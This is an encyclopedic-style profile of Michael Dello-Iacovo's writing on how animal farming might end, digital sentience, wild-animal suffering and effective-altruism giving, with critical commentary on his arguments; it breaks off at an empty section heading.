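# Michael Dello-Iacovo's writing on AI, sentience and effective altruism

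## Who Michael Dello-Iacovo is and what he has written

Michael Dello-Iacovo is an Australian space scientist and animal advocate. Since the mid-2010s he has posted essays, questions and comments on his own blog and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. His subjects include the future of animal farming, the suffering of wild animals, sentience in computers and the risks of asteroid deflection. Most of the pieces are short. The most developed is an essay on how animal farming might end. It comes from his two years at the Sentience Institute, an American research organization that studies how people come to extend moral concern to new kinds of beings.

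Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. A donor with $5,000 who takes this approach compares what different charities achieve per dollar and gives to the one that achieves the most, rather than simply to the most familiar one.

### Career

Dello-Iacovo says in a profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, that he became involved in effective altruism projects in 2015. He was chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia from 2016 to 2017. In 2016 he pledged to give away everything he earned above A$45,000 a year. According to his biography on Sentientism, a website and podcast about ethics, the pledge would have covered a parliamentary salary if he had been elected.

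Dello-Iacovo left a job in industry for a full-time doctorate. Around the same time, he became a candidate for the Animal Justice Party, a small Australian party that campaigns for animals. His candidacy gave him a remote chance of earning a parliamentary salary. He later wrote on the Forum, under the name MichaelDello, that he had run several times and was deputy convener of the party's New South Wales branch.

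Dello-Iacovo has a doctorate in what he calls astrogeophysics. In his thesis, he applied seismic methods to space exploration, with an emphasis on off-Earth mining and asteroid deflection. Seismologists work out what lies inside a body from the way vibrations travel through it. On an asteroid, this could help a mining company decide where to dig and help engineers planning a deflection find out whether they would be pushing on solid rock or loose rubble. He has also written that deflection technology, part of his own field of research, might do more harm than good.

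From 2022 to 2024 he was strategy lead and researcher at the Sentience Institute. Before that, he had asked Forum readers for advice on a career combining animal advocacy with concern for the long-term future, and the job closely matched that description. After leaving, he looked for similar research, communications or strategy work and started a YouTube channel on science and ethics, which he hoped might provide part of his income.

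He went into energy policy instead, joining Energy Consumers Australia in mid-2024. The non-profit has about 25 staff and represents households and small businesses in the electricity market. In *Lessons from 1.5 years in energy consumer advocacy*, a Forum post from late 2025 or early 2026, Dello-Iacovo wrote that he took the job mainly for career development and for "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work to donate more. He also expected expertise in energy policy to become useful for work on AI, because data centers use a great deal of electricity. By the time of the post he had left for another energy job, which he expected to involve cutting emissions directly.

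His paid work since mid-2024 has therefore not been about animals or digital minds, though he has remained somewhat involved with both subjects. He gave $600 through Manifund to a project named AI Animals and Digital Minds 2025, commenting that the intersection of AI and animals "seems highly neglected". His later Forum contributions include short notes on fish deaths at power stations and on data centers in space.

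### The ideas he starts from

Much of this work depends on sentience, the capacity for felt experience, such as pleasure and suffering. A dog feels pain when it burns its paw, but few people think a thermostat feels anything when it responds to heat. Digital sentience, which Dello-Iacovo also calls "artificial sentience", would be sentience in a computer system.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. A country that outlaws cruelty to dogs for the dogs' own sake has put dogs at least partly inside its circle, but it may still leave chickens outside.

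Dello-Iacovo gave the fullest account of his ethics in an interview with the site Sentientism, recorded while he was a doctoral candidate. The site shares its name with a worldview, which its founders sum up as "evidence, reason & compassion for all sentient beings". In the interview he identified with consequentialism and utilitarianism. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians also hold that the results that count are gains and losses in wellbeing, added up across everyone affected, with no one's wellbeing counting for more because of who they are.

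Dello-Iacovo has claimed that "the only things sentient minds can value are suffering and wellbeing." On this view, when people think they value something else, either it is a means to wellbeing or they are tricking themselves.

Philosophers have long disputed this strong claim. The best-known counterexample is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any pleasant experiences they liked, for life, while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, apparently because they care about really doing things and knowing real people, as well as how their lives feel. Dello-Iacovo's remark about self-deception suggests the reply that these people misread their own motives. But that reply could explain away any counterexample, so it needs independent evidence that the people who refuse are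 mistaken.

A person could accept the theory that suffering and wellbeing are all that anyone can value and still care only about their own. Dello-Iacovo makes a separate commitment in *Michael Dello-Iacovo*, his entry on the Sentientism site: "Suffering matters, no matter who experiences it." His writing on animals and machines relies far more on this commitment than on the theory. A reader who thinks that truth or friendship matters for its own sake can reject the theory and still agree that a pig's pain counts.

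The conversation also covered insects, digital minds and aliens. Dello-Iacovo called sentientism "future proof" because someone who already cares about every sentient being needs no new principle when a new kind appears. The principle doesn't help determine which beings are sentient, which is a factual question. He and his host discussed panpsychism, the theory that consciousness exists everywhere in nature, even in particles. The episode notes include the thought that a conscious electron would have very boring experiences and still not be sentient. Sentience in this sense requires experiences that feel good or bad, not just awareness.

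If suffering counts equally wherever it occurs, then it matters how much there is and how much time and money it takes to reduce it. This leads to cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide where to spend the next hour or dollar. For instance, someone might ask whether $1,000 does more good spent on malaria nets or on a campaign against battery cages.

Such comparisons get harder when the outcomes are uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* gives the example of an option with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths. On average, this option would save 36 lives and cause 18 deaths, a net gain of 18 lives. Many people would still prefer a smaller, surer benefit, especially since both percentages are only estimates. Dello-Iacovo raised a version of this problem in an early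 Forum post, asking whether it is selfish to avoid long-shot causes out of risk aversion.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are a key factor in what we should do now. A longtermist might favor work on preventing engineered pandemics over treating a present disease, because a bad enough pandemic could also prevent all future generations from existing. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Examples include the impact of a very large asteroid and a permanent worldwide dictatorship, even one that everyone survived.

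Many discussions of longtermism focus on human beings and their descendants. In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) argue that defining longtermism this way is a mistake, and that longtermists should care what the future is like for all sentient beings. They warn that indifference to animals could make the use of animals as resources worse in both scale and kind. Dello-Iacovo's work at the Sentience Institute started from the same broad position. On this view, human survival is not enough to make the future good, because a long and prosperous human future could also contain vast animal suffering.

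### Where he published

Dello-Iacovo's main venue is the Forum, where his account, MichaelDello, had 13 posts as of April 2024. They include a review of the book *Doing Good Better*, an announcement of an online course in movement building and a notice about a way to make donations to the Against Malaria Foundation go further. He has also commented on LessWrong, a related site about reasoning and AI. He hosted a podcast, *Morality is Hard*, on why everyday ethical choices are harder than they look, and ran a YouTube channel under the name Vegan Space Scientist.

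The same work often appears in more than one of these venues. The Forum posts on asteroids and on wild animals are copies of posts from his blog, and the asteroid argument also appears in a video. The farming essay, *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* (2022), appeared on both the Sentience Institute's blog and the Forum. There are therefore far fewer distinct arguments than places where they appear, and the extra copies add no evidence for them.

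The table lists the posts most important for understanding his views, along with the institute's two annual summaries. The ranks are by score among his own Forum posts, as of April 2024.

| Post | Date | Rank by score | Score and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question on whether it is selfish to avoid long-shot causes out of risk aversion | about 2016 | 8th | – |
| *Why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad* | about 2020 | 4th | 10 comments |
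| *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories* | December 2022 | 1st | – |
| *Sentience Institute 2022 End of Year Summary* | end of 2022 | 2nd | – |
| *Sentience Institute 2023 End of Year Summary* | end of 2023 | 5th | – |
| *Applying speciesism to wild-animal suffering* | before April 2024 | 6th | 20 points, 4 comments |
| *Lessons from 1.5 years in energy consumer advocacy* | late 2025 or early 2026 | – | 13 points, 3 comments |

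The readership was modest. The post in sixth place had a score of 20 on the Forum, based on readers' votes, so the seven titles below it probably scored no higher. Around 2023, after about eight years in the movement, the account MichaelDello had 134 comments and 456 karma, the running total of votes on a member's posts and comments. Some popular posts on the Forum have each received more karma than that.

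There was even less debate about the posts than the small comment counts suggest. The three comments under the energy post are an exchange between Dello-Iacovo and one reader, who works in global health policy. Another time, Dello-Iacovo told a critic that he had read the feedback but had not had time to write a proper response. When a post drew few objections, it was most likely because few people examined it, so the lack of objections should not be taken as agreement.

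There are small signs that the ideas spread, though only as a suggestion for research. *Research into the dual-use risks of asteroid safety*, a project idea for the Future Fund, a grantmaker that collapsed in 2022, quoted Dello-Iacovo's call for a cost-benefit analysis of deflection technology.

### His own views and his employers' output

Four of his seven highest-scoring Forum posts came out of his job at the Sentience Institute: the farming essay, the two annual summaries and a job advertisement. The summaries and the advertisement are poor evidence of what Dello-Iacovo personally believes, because they are the institute's communications. The institute's podcast is poor evidence too. When he recommended "our recent interview with Matti Wilks" to Forum readers for its discussion of why children show less bias against animals than adults do, he was pointing them to a guest's research.

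The farming essay is harder to attribute to Dello-Iacovo alone, but it is fair to treat it as his argument, made within his employer's research program. He signed it with his job title, and Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the institute, edited it. The essay also draws on the institute's own studies and on Anthis's book about the end of animal farming, so it is not an independent check on the institute's outlook. But Dello-Iacovo wrote it in the first person and gave the conclusions as his own, saying that the arguments had "slightly updated" his view of which route out of animal farming is better.

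He wrote the asteroid, wild-animal and risk-aversion posts on his own, without institutional backing. They are also more tentative, and read more like questions to other readers than finished papers. His comments are even looser. After suggesting that a small, embarrassing AI failure might lead people to take safety seriously, he called the idea a "complete spitball". When he commented on animal politics, he disclosed his party membership and said he had reviewed a draft of the post under discussion.

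Dello-Iacovo's most explicit disclaimer opens his post *Lessons from 1.5 years in energy consumer advocacy*, where he states that the views are his own and do not represent Energy Consumers Australia. He added that he had spent 11 hours on the post, that nobody had peer reviewed it, and that he had used AI heavily for both research and writing.

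## How animal farming ends, and what that means for AI and digital minds

In his December 2022 essay on farming, Dello-Iacovo wrote that ending animal farming would end the suffering of farmed animals, but that humanity may survive for a very long time afterwards. He argued that the way farming ended could affect how people then treat other beings, including wild animals and sentient computers. MichaelDello made the same point in a Forum comment about modeling existential risk: "The way in which problems end may have implications for future problems."

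In the essay, Dello-Iacovo asked what kind of route, or "trajectory", out of animal farming we are on, whether we can change it, and what each trajectory would mean for later moral problems. On a social trajectory, farming ends mainly because people come to care more about animals. On a technological trajectory, it ends mainly because people switch to cheaper or better substitutes, such as plant-based burgers or cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells.

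### Which route is better

Most changes have both social and technological causes. In a footnote, Dello-Iacovo defined an event as "driven primarily by social change" if removing half of the social actions behind it would be more likely to prevent it than removing half of the technological ones. Suppose a country stops farming chickens after years of protests and years of research on cultured meat. If the farms would have stayed open with half as many protests, but would have closed even with half as much research, the change was mainly social. We can't rerun history to check, and people could disagree about what counts as half the protests. Dello-Iacovo admitted that the definition was "still imprecise".

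Dello-Iacovo's impression was that technology would end animal farming if current trends continued. In the polls he cited, 3–5% of American adults reported being vegetarian, a share that had changed little since about 2000. US sales of plant-based products grew about twice as fast as food sales overall in 2021. He added that cultured meat might never become cheap at scale, and that most people might not want to eat it.

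American support for banning slaughterhouses looks shallow, though other polls seemed to show that animal farming could also end through social change. In one of those polls, 47% of Americans supported a ban. In Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, an experiment with 700 Americans, only 7.9% did when the survey included arguments for and against it.

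Dello-Iacovo nevertheless thought a social route would probably lead to a better future. His main reason was spillover, in which a change in attitudes to one group carries over to another. Someone who gives up pork because pigs suffer, rather than because soy sausages are cheaper, has a reason to worry about fish too, and perhaps about sentient computers. He also feared that people would get used to waiting for technology to make moral choices easy, which would be dangerous when a problem has no technical solution.

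The Forum post *Could it be a (bad) lock-in to replace factory farming* argues that cheap cultured meat would do nothing for animals farmed for fashion materials, pigments, medicines and experiments. A widespread belief that farming animals is wrong might help them.

Some social campaigns lack this advantage. Dello-Iacovo thought appeals to self-interest, such as the health benefits of plant-based food, might not lead to a better future than new technology would. He also noted that new technology might cause less conflict, because social change is more closely tied to existing disputes.

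His overall conclusion was tentative. He had moved slightly towards preferring social routes and towards believing that the choice of route matters, and he did not recommend that donors stop funding cultured meat.

### How moral gains slip back

Better attitudes can improve the long-term future only if they last. Dello-Iacovo used the term "rubber banding", which he credited to Anthis, for moral progress that slips back. In position rubber banding, conditions return to where they would have been without a campaign. In slope rubber banding, the campaign's gains remain, but further progress returns to its earlier speed.

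His example was a campaign that persuades egg producers to stop using cages. Position rubber banding would be an industry backlash that brings the cages back within six years. In slope rubber banding, the cages would stay out, but opponents would block the campaigns that this victory inspired abroad.

As an invented example, suppose a campaign's gain over the baseline grows from 0 to 3 units between years 3 and 6. With position rubber banding, the gain then shrinks to 0 by year 9, and the total benefit is 9 unit-years (a unit-year is one unit of benefit lasting one year). With slope rubber banding, the gain stays at 3 units, and the total reaches 46.5 unit-years by year 20. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the gain kept growing by one unit a year.

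| Illustrative case | Total by year 9 | Total by year 20 | Total by year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position rubber banding | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Slope rubber banding | 13.5 | 46.5 | 286.5 |
| No rubber banding | 18 | 144.5 | 4,704.5 |

Over a long enough period, whether a gain lasts matters more than its initial size. A campaign with twice the gain would still produce only 18 unit-years if opponents reversed it on the same schedule.

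Dello-Iacovo suspected that position rubber banding is uncommon, because well-known gains such as wider voting rights have mostly lasted. But he pointed out that people may mainly remember the victories that survived. His possible counterexamples were the effects of Iran's 1979 revolution on women's rights and the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had protected abortion rights.

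He argued that if gains do tend to slip back, advocates should get them written into law while they have the support. Egg producers that have already gone cage-free may help, since a law would force their competitors to bear the same costs. Laws can also fail. The International Whaling Commission's 1986 moratorium did not stop Japan from catching hundreds of whales a year for what it called research, and in 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling.

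Dello-Iacovo treated such laws as a mild form of value lock-in, an event after which values or practices become hard or impossible to change. Settling other star systems could be an extreme form, because nobody on Earth could easily change what the settlers did, such as farming animals or bringing wild ecosystems with them.

Inventing a technology is also a kind of lock-in, since societies rarely forget how to make useful things. This counts in favor of the technological route. Once companies can make good cultured meat, later generations will probably still be able to make it, even if they care less about animals.

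### What AI changes

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI systems rapidly become far more capable than people. Dello-Iacovo thought one likely by 2100. He focused mainly on takeoffs in which AI is aligned, meaning it pursues the values people intended it to have. His argument depends on whether animal farming ends before or after takeoff.

If farming ends before takeoff, the steps are:

1. Aligned AI takes on the values that are common when people build it.
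2. A social end to farming leaves people with more concern for animals than a technological end would.
3. This concern extends to other sentient beings, including digital minds.
4. AI built after a social end to farming would therefore probably care more about animals and digital minds.

If takeoff comes before farming ends, the steps are:

1. Aligned AI takes on the values that are common when people build it.
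2. A society that still farms animals has less concern for them.
3. The AI is therefore more likely to let animal farming continue, and to make it more efficient.
4. To avoid this, advocates should end farming as quickly as possible, by whichever route is fastest.

These conclusions conflict if technology is the faster route. Suppose new foods could end farming in 30 years and moral persuasion could end it in 50. If takeoff is 60 years away, either route would end farming before then, and persuasion would leave better values behind. But only new foods would end it in time if takeoff is 40 years away.

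If takeoff is 10 years away, neither will, and the case for speed is weaker. People's attitudes to animals at takeoff would then be what matters, so changing minds could help even while the farms stayed open. More generally, ending farming quickly through technology would improve the AI's values only if it also improved people's attitudes. There is some reason to think it would, because Dello-Iacovo cited research by Bratanova and colleagues and by Bastian and colleagues suggesting that eating animal products leads people to attribute less of a mind to animals.

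Takeoff also changes the value of speeding up an invention. Dello-Iacovo thought inventors often only make a technology arrive sooner. Joseph Swan, for example, was working on a light bulb well before Thomas Edison. Getting cultured meat five years earlier would make little difference over a thousand years, unless takeoff happened during those five years.

Both arguments assume that AI will inherit prevailing human values, and this is their weakest step. A company could train its AI to protect animals even though most of its customers eat meat, or to follow each user's wishes on the subject. In a footnote, Dello-Iacovo acknowledged that if AI is misaligned and pursues some arbitrary goal, how farming ended may make little difference.

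The claim that concern for animals extends to digital minds has some support. In a survey of Americans, the Sentience Institute (2022) found that people who showed more moral concern for animals and the environment also tended to show more for sentient AI. But this correlation may exist because some people are more compassionate in general, in which case persuading someone to care about chickens would not necessarily make them care about digital minds.

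### Evidence from history and surveys

Dello-Iacovo used whaling to show that a substitute may not end a harmful practice. He cited the sociologist Richard York, who argues that fossil fuels did more to make whaling cheaper, by powering modern ships, than to save whales by replacing whale oil, as many people assume. New uses for whale oil, such as margarine, kept up demand. York says whaling declined only after hunters had killed most of the whales.

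Whaling is an imperfect comparison for farming. Engines made whales cheaper to catch, but cultured meat does not make chickens cheaper to raise. Farmers can also breed more chickens, so scarcity won't end chicken farming. Whaling is evidence that replacement can fail, but not that moral persuasion would have ended whaling sooner.

The abolition of slavery is better evidence that a social movement can end a profitable practice. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that industrialization had made slavery unprofitable. Dello-Iacovo countered with Seymour Drescher's estimate that abolition cost Britain 5% of its GDP, and with the philosopher Will MacAskill's view that slavery might have lasted decades or centuries longer without the Quakers' early campaigning. But enslaved people could speak, organize and revolt, and Dello-Iacovo acknowledged that animals cannot campaign for themselves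 as many oppressed people have.

Harris (2020), in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition*, also tested how people respond to information about the new foods. Participants who read about cultured meat and realistic plant-based products became less opposed to animal farming than those who read about simpler plant-based foods or an unrelated topic. Dello-Iacovo suggested that people may think animal farming will end without their help, or may find the new foods unnatural or unappealing. He called this single study "very limited evidence".

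Economic theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. In the model used in *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, introducing a new meat alternative should increase moral concern about conventional farming, or at least not reduce it. Harris also measured how people responded to reading about the products, and people who had eaten them for years might react differently.

Dello-Iacovo's evidence that ethical motives make people stick to a vegan diet is weaker. It comes from a 2014 survey by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates. Among current vegetarians and vegans, 68% gave animal protection as a motive, compared with 27% of those who had gone back to eating meat. The figures for health were 69% and 58%.

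This gap cannot show that caring about animals made people persist. People who stay vegetarian for years may come to care about animals after changing their diet, and people who gave up may understate a motive they failed to live up to. Dello-Iacovo noted that ethical reasons can come after a change of diet. Faunalytics' *Going Vegan Or Vegetarian*, a later study of people changing their diets, found that health, animal and environmental motives had no effect on how successful people were. That counts against his inference about individuals, though a whole society might behave differently.

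### What readers answered

The Forum copy of the essay drew eight comments, including Dello-Iacovo's replies. The most detailed criticism came from a reader who doubted that the end of animal farming would set a precedent for anything. The reader argued that politicians and shoppers do not consult the history of whale oil or the slave trade when they make decisions. The reader also warned that nobody can really measure moral progress as a single number, so the rubber-banding graphs were "thinking tools at best".

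Both points are fair. The precedent argument needs some mechanism, such as laws, school lessons or lasting campaign groups, to carry the lesson from one issue to the next. Dello-Iacovo thanked the reader but did not answer the objections.

Another reader, Alix Ramillon, worried that if AI helped to end farming, people might wrongly decide that their own efforts against animal suffering mattered less than technology. This concern, which nobody replied to, resembles Dello-Iacovo's fear that people would learn to wait for technical solutions.

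When a third reader asked which social campaigns he found most promising, Dello-Iacovo named laws that would lock in small victories. He was encouraged that a proposed slaughterhouse ban in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, had almost passed. He thought local supporters mostly objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby, but said that "in some ways that doesn't matter". This is in tension with his argument in the essay that campaigns based on self-interest may do little to widen the moral circle. Such a law could still protect animals, but it would be weak evidence that people had come to care about them.

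### Animals in recent work on the long-term future

Philosophers have since made a fuller case for including animals in longtermism. Browning and Veit (2026) write that longtermists have focused "almost exclusively" on humans. They note that MacAskill gave animals only one subsection in *What We Owe the Future*, which brought longtermism to a wide public. According to *Longtermism and animals*, a Forum summary of their chapter, they argue that counting animals could change longtermist conclusions by several orders of magnitude. They list ending factory farming and expanding the moral circle as possible interventions. Their argument supports Dello-Iacovo's choice of subject, but not his preference for a social route.

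Other writers question whether social progress would survive advanced AI. *A pessimistic perspective on animal welfare social change*, a Forum post, raises the possibility that humans who no longer suffered would lose interest in animal suffering, or even the ability to sympathize with it. If so, a social victory won before takeoff could be lost afterwards. *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in* proposes planning for economic upheavals, including those caused by AI, so that moral progress can survive them. The post presents this as an addition to present-day animal advocacy.

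### Digital minds

By the time the farming essay appeared, the Sentience Institute had made digital minds its main subject. Dello-Iacovo posted its annual summaries, which described the research and asked for donations. In the survey the institute reported in 2022, about 75% of Americans agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% that they deserve a place in the moral circle. According to the next year's summary, moral concern for AI had risen since 2021, and 39% supported a "bill of rights" for sentient robots and AIs. These questions were mostly about hypothetical machines, and people can endorse respect for such machines without giving anything up. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) presented the 2021 and 2023 results, from a total sample of 3,500, in a research paper.

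Dello-Iacovo also hosted six episodes of the Sentience Institute's podcast between August 2022 and February 2024, most of them about AI or robots. In the first episode, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He feared that developers could copy a suffering program many times before anyone understood what they had made.

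Metzinger proposed the moratorium, and Dello-Iacovo agreed with much of the reasoning. In the Sentience Institute interview, he said that waiting until we know better "seems like a no brainer". He also suggested that artificial suffering might be easier to prevent than factory farming, because no established industry depends on it yet. In the institute's survey, 58% of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI. He found this encouraging but doubted that many of them would vote on the issue.

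In the last episode, Sentience Institute's *Eric Schwitzgebel on user perception of the moral status of AI* (2024), Schwitzgebel, an American philosopher, argued that companies should design AI systems so that their appearance matches their moral status. A company should not put a sentient machine in a bland box that nobody cares about, or make a non-sentient chatbot so lovable that users make serious sacrifices for it.

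Dello-Iacovo raised a counterargument he had heard, that people who spend years learning to treat chatbots as objects may lock in the belief that AI can never be sentient. Schwitzgebel replied that a sentient system should look and behave so differently that old habits wouldn't apply to it. This answer depends on companies following the design rule, and Schwitzgebel expected some of them to have financial reasons not to.

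Dello-Iacovo also asked whether large numbers could make up for a small chance of sentience. For illustration, if each of a billion programs had a 0.1% chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient programs would be a million. Schwitzgebel didn't reject the point, but said that being possibly sentient is not the same as deserving substantial moral concern.

The institute continued this work after Dello-Iacovo left. Pauketat (2026) wrote in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the future wellbeing of all sentient beings depends on the norms people establish now.

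Dello-Iacovo's most direct remark about how to create minds is in a short LessWrong comment, posted under the name michael_dello. He wrote that he was often confused when people called it dystopian to create people who are happy with their role in life, as in the novel *Brave New World*. That sounded to him like the goal. He wrote that creating sentient minds that are happy with their lives "seems much better than creating them randomly".

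This fits his view that only suffering and wellbeing ultimately matter. Many people would object that a mind designed to enjoy serving others has been wronged, however happy it is, because someone else chose its purpose for their own benefit. His reasoning could also justify breeding chickens that enjoy life in a cage. A utilitarian could accept that this would be better than today's farms and still prefer not to breed the chickens, or to give them better lives outside. Dello-Iacovo compared happy minds only with random ones, so his comment doesn't settle whether anyone should create such minds.

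## Animal advocacy and wild-animal suffering

Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live in the wild, including from natural causes such as hunger, parasites and predators. Closing every farm would not help most of these animals. Dello-Iacovo discussed wild-animal suffering in a short Forum post, *Applying speciesism to wild-animal suffering*.

Speciesism is bias in favor of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Dello-Iacovo took this definition from the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and likened speciesism to racism and sexism. He had seen people argue that it is speciesist to think humans have a right to intervene in wild animals' lives, and he argued the opposite.

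### Is it speciesist to ignore wild animals?

Most people think it is bad when a person starves or falls ill, even if nobody caused it, and they try to help. A starving animal suffers too, and Dello-Iacovo wrote that a suffering individual "doesn't intrinsically care where the suffering came from". He concluded that it is speciesist to care about natural suffering in humans but not in other animals.

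He also mentioned the more pessimistic view that the average wild animal suffers so much it would be better off not being born. He attributed this view to others, and his argument doesn't depend on it, because a fox's suffering from worms would matter even if most foxes had good lives.

The argument works only against people who have no other reason for treating the two cases differently. Someone who gives to famine relief but leaves a starving deer alone need not be biased against deer. They may believe that aid agencies know how to feed people, and may also believe, rightly or wrongly, that feeding deer would only produce more deer to starve next winter.

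Dello-Iacovo's conclusion also does not fully answer the view he set out to address. His opponents said that intervening is speciesist, and he replied that not caring is speciesist. Both could be true, since people can care about animals and still be overbearing towards them.

One reader raised the related problem that the comparison won't persuade some activists, because they say outsiders have no right to intervene in the lives of an oppressed human group either. Someone asked in reply whether these activists would also object to helping young children, who, like wild animals, are vulnerable and unable to govern themselves. The answer was that a few people do object, because they think children have a right to autonomy, though more people accept intervention for children than for adults.

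Most readers will find the example of children persuasive, because few people would leave a sick toddler untreated out of respect for its independence. But some political theorists compare wild animals to sovereign nations, which outsiders should leave to run their own affairs. *Crucial Questions in the Debate about Humanitarian Intervention in Nature*, from the Swiss organization GBS Schweiz, answers them with an argument from the philosopher Oscar Horta. He argues that almost all wild animals die shortly after birth, because many species produce huge numbers of young. If so, the wild resembles a "chronically failed state", with little claim to sovereignty. Species that have few young and raise them carefully might be exceptions.

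In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves accept that we have some obligation to reduce suffering in the wild, although other considerations could outweigh it. They object to large interventions because ecosystems are too complicated for anyone to predict whether intervening would reduce suffering or increase it.

Vaccinating foxes against rabies shows the difficulty on a small scale. European governments have put out vaccine baits since the late 1970s, mainly to protect people and livestock. The vaccine spares foxes a terrible death, but if more foxes survive, more voles may be eaten alive. Dello-Iacovo's post proposed no intervention, so this difficulty doesn't refute it. If he is right, his argument justifies studying how to help wild animals, but not yet altering ecosystems.

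### Taking wild animals to other planets

People can decide against creating another ecosystem even if they don't fully understand an existing one. They could face this choice with terraforming, which means changing a planet's atmosphere and surface so that living things can survive there. Dello-Iacovo discussed terraforming in his interview with Sentientism, and by late 2016 he had written *On terraforming, wild-animal suffering and the far future*.

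Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, points readers to that piece at the start of his own essay on the subject. He complains that people who want to bring life to Mars almost always ignore what the animals would feel, though many would die young from disease or predators. He compares this to the old question of why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature, and says future humans should ask themselves the same question before creating new ecosystems.

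Some people disagree with Tomasik about what is valuable. He discusses Michael Mautner, who proposed spreading life through the galaxy to maximize biomass multiplied by how long it lasts, measured in kilogram-years. By that measure alone, a ton of starving animals is worth as much as a ton of thriving ones. Mautner added that quality of life matters too, but he valued living things even if they feel nothing. Someone who bases value on sentience, as Dello-Iacovo does, would see no value in a planet covered only with bacteria.

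Terraformed planets may also hold only a small part of the suffering in the long-term future. The Forum post *A vision for anthropocentrism to supplant wild animal suffering* predicts that people will mostly build efficient artificial habitats with little wilderness. In a 2019 comment on the post, Tomasik agreed that terraforming would probably be a brief stage before a much larger artificial future. He also largely agreed with Anthis, of the Sentience Institute, that farmed animals are a better model than wild ones for most far-future suffering. If they are right, attitudes to farmed animals and digital minds deserve more attention than plans to terraform Mars.

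### Fish and power stations

In 2026 Dello-Iacovo wrote about wild animals again in a "quick take", a short note on the Forum. Most coal and nuclear power stations, and to a lesser extent gas ones, draw large volumes of cooling water from rivers and lakes. Fish die when the flow traps them against the intake filters. Eggs, larvae and small fish pass through the filters and die in the pumps and heat exchangers. Some stations also return the water warmer, which leaves less oxygen in the river and increases the animals' need for it.

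His example was Bay Shore, a coal plant in Ohio that killed about 46 million fish and 2.2 billion eggs and larvae in 2005–06. He thought such deaths were relevant to anyone assessing new demand for electricity, including demand from computing. The note was part of his longer piece on data centers in space.

He was about 50% sure that the world total exceeds 500 billion deaths a year, counting fish, eggs and larvae. He declined to calculate a total from Bay Shore because he didn't know how typical it was. If its count covers one year, about 220 plants like it would kill 500 billion a year. The world has thousands of thermal power stations, so the figure is possible. But many of them use cooling towers, which need far less intake water, and Bay Shore may be unusually deadly.

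The table applies Bay Shore's mix of fish, eggs and larvae to his world figure.

| | Fish | Eggs and larvae | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Shore, 2005–06 | 46 million | 2.2 billion | about 2.25 billion |
| World total of 500 billion, same mix | about 10 billion | about 490 billion | 500 billion |

A reader who had never heard of fish eggs having moral weight asked for a source. Dello-Iacovo apologized for giving the impression that they do and said he had included the eggs only to show the scale. He suggested that someone might value eggs because they will eventually become sentient, but he did not hold that view. He thought it "pretty unlikely" that eggs matter on a roughly utilitarian view, since there is only weak evidence that even newly hatched larvae are sentient.

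This concession removes most of the deaths in his worldwide estimate, because eggs and larvae made up 98% of the deaths at Bay Shore. If they don't count, the estimate falls to about 10 billion fish, which is still more than one for every person alive.

It is also unclear whether these deaths add to suffering overall. Dello-Iacovo noted that many of the fish would have died young anyway, and that the intakes don't reduce fish populations, which might be enough for an ecologist who wants the species to survive. Someone concerned with each fish would need to know whether dying against a filter is worse than starving or being eaten, and whether the fish would otherwise have had a life worth living. Dello-Iacovo did not claim to know. He presented the deaths as a neglected side effect of electricity use, and expected them to decline as renewables replace thermal plants.

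### Donations, veganism and offsetting

Dello-Iacovo is vegan, and had been for eight years when he mentioned his diet in a comment posted as MichaelDello. But he thinks some vegans overrate what their diet achieves. Replying to someone who had tried to quantify its impact, MichaelDello wrote that he had always assumed veganism did little compared with donating to effective animal charities, but was "a little shocked" at how little.

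He argued that people could do more good by eating modestly and giving the savings to a group such as the Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals, than by being vegan and eating at fancy restaurants all the time. For example, someone who swaps a $100 restaurant meal for a $20 one each week would have about $4,000 a year to give. He made a similar point about rescuing a cat, which needs meat and costs money that could save many other animals.

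The comparison between diet and donations depends on how many animals a charity spares per dollar, which is hard to measure. A campaign's benefits can disappear if companies break their promises. People also often don't have to choose one or the other. Dello-Iacovo said the ideal was to do both, and he thought he spent significantly less on food as a vegan than he had before, which leaves someone like him more money to donate.

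He has continued to donate. In a later comment, he reported giving $10,000 to the Good Ancestors Project, which was all of his after-tax income above $59,000 in the previous financial year.

If donations can help animals more than a change of diet, people might eat meat and pay a charity to make up for it, as some airline passengers pay to offset their carbon emissions. Dello-Iacovo wondered whether this might catch on faster than mass veganism. Most people he had suggested it to were horrified. He also advised caution, because he feared the public would treat offsetting as an excuse to eat meat without giving any more to effective charities. He gave no evidence for this, but it is a reason to avoid promoting offsets even if a particular donor's offset works.

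Animal offsets also differ morally from carbon offsets, because keeping a ton of carbon dioxide out of the air can cancel the warming from another ton, while a donation that spares one chicken does nothing for the one on the donor's plate. Dello-Iacovo recognized that his view was "a very hard sell" for deontologists, who judge acts by duties as well as results. Few people would let someone offset an assault by funding a hospital. Anyone who rejects speciesism and accepts offsets for chickens has to either explain why the human case is different or accept offsets for harming humans too.

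### Small parties

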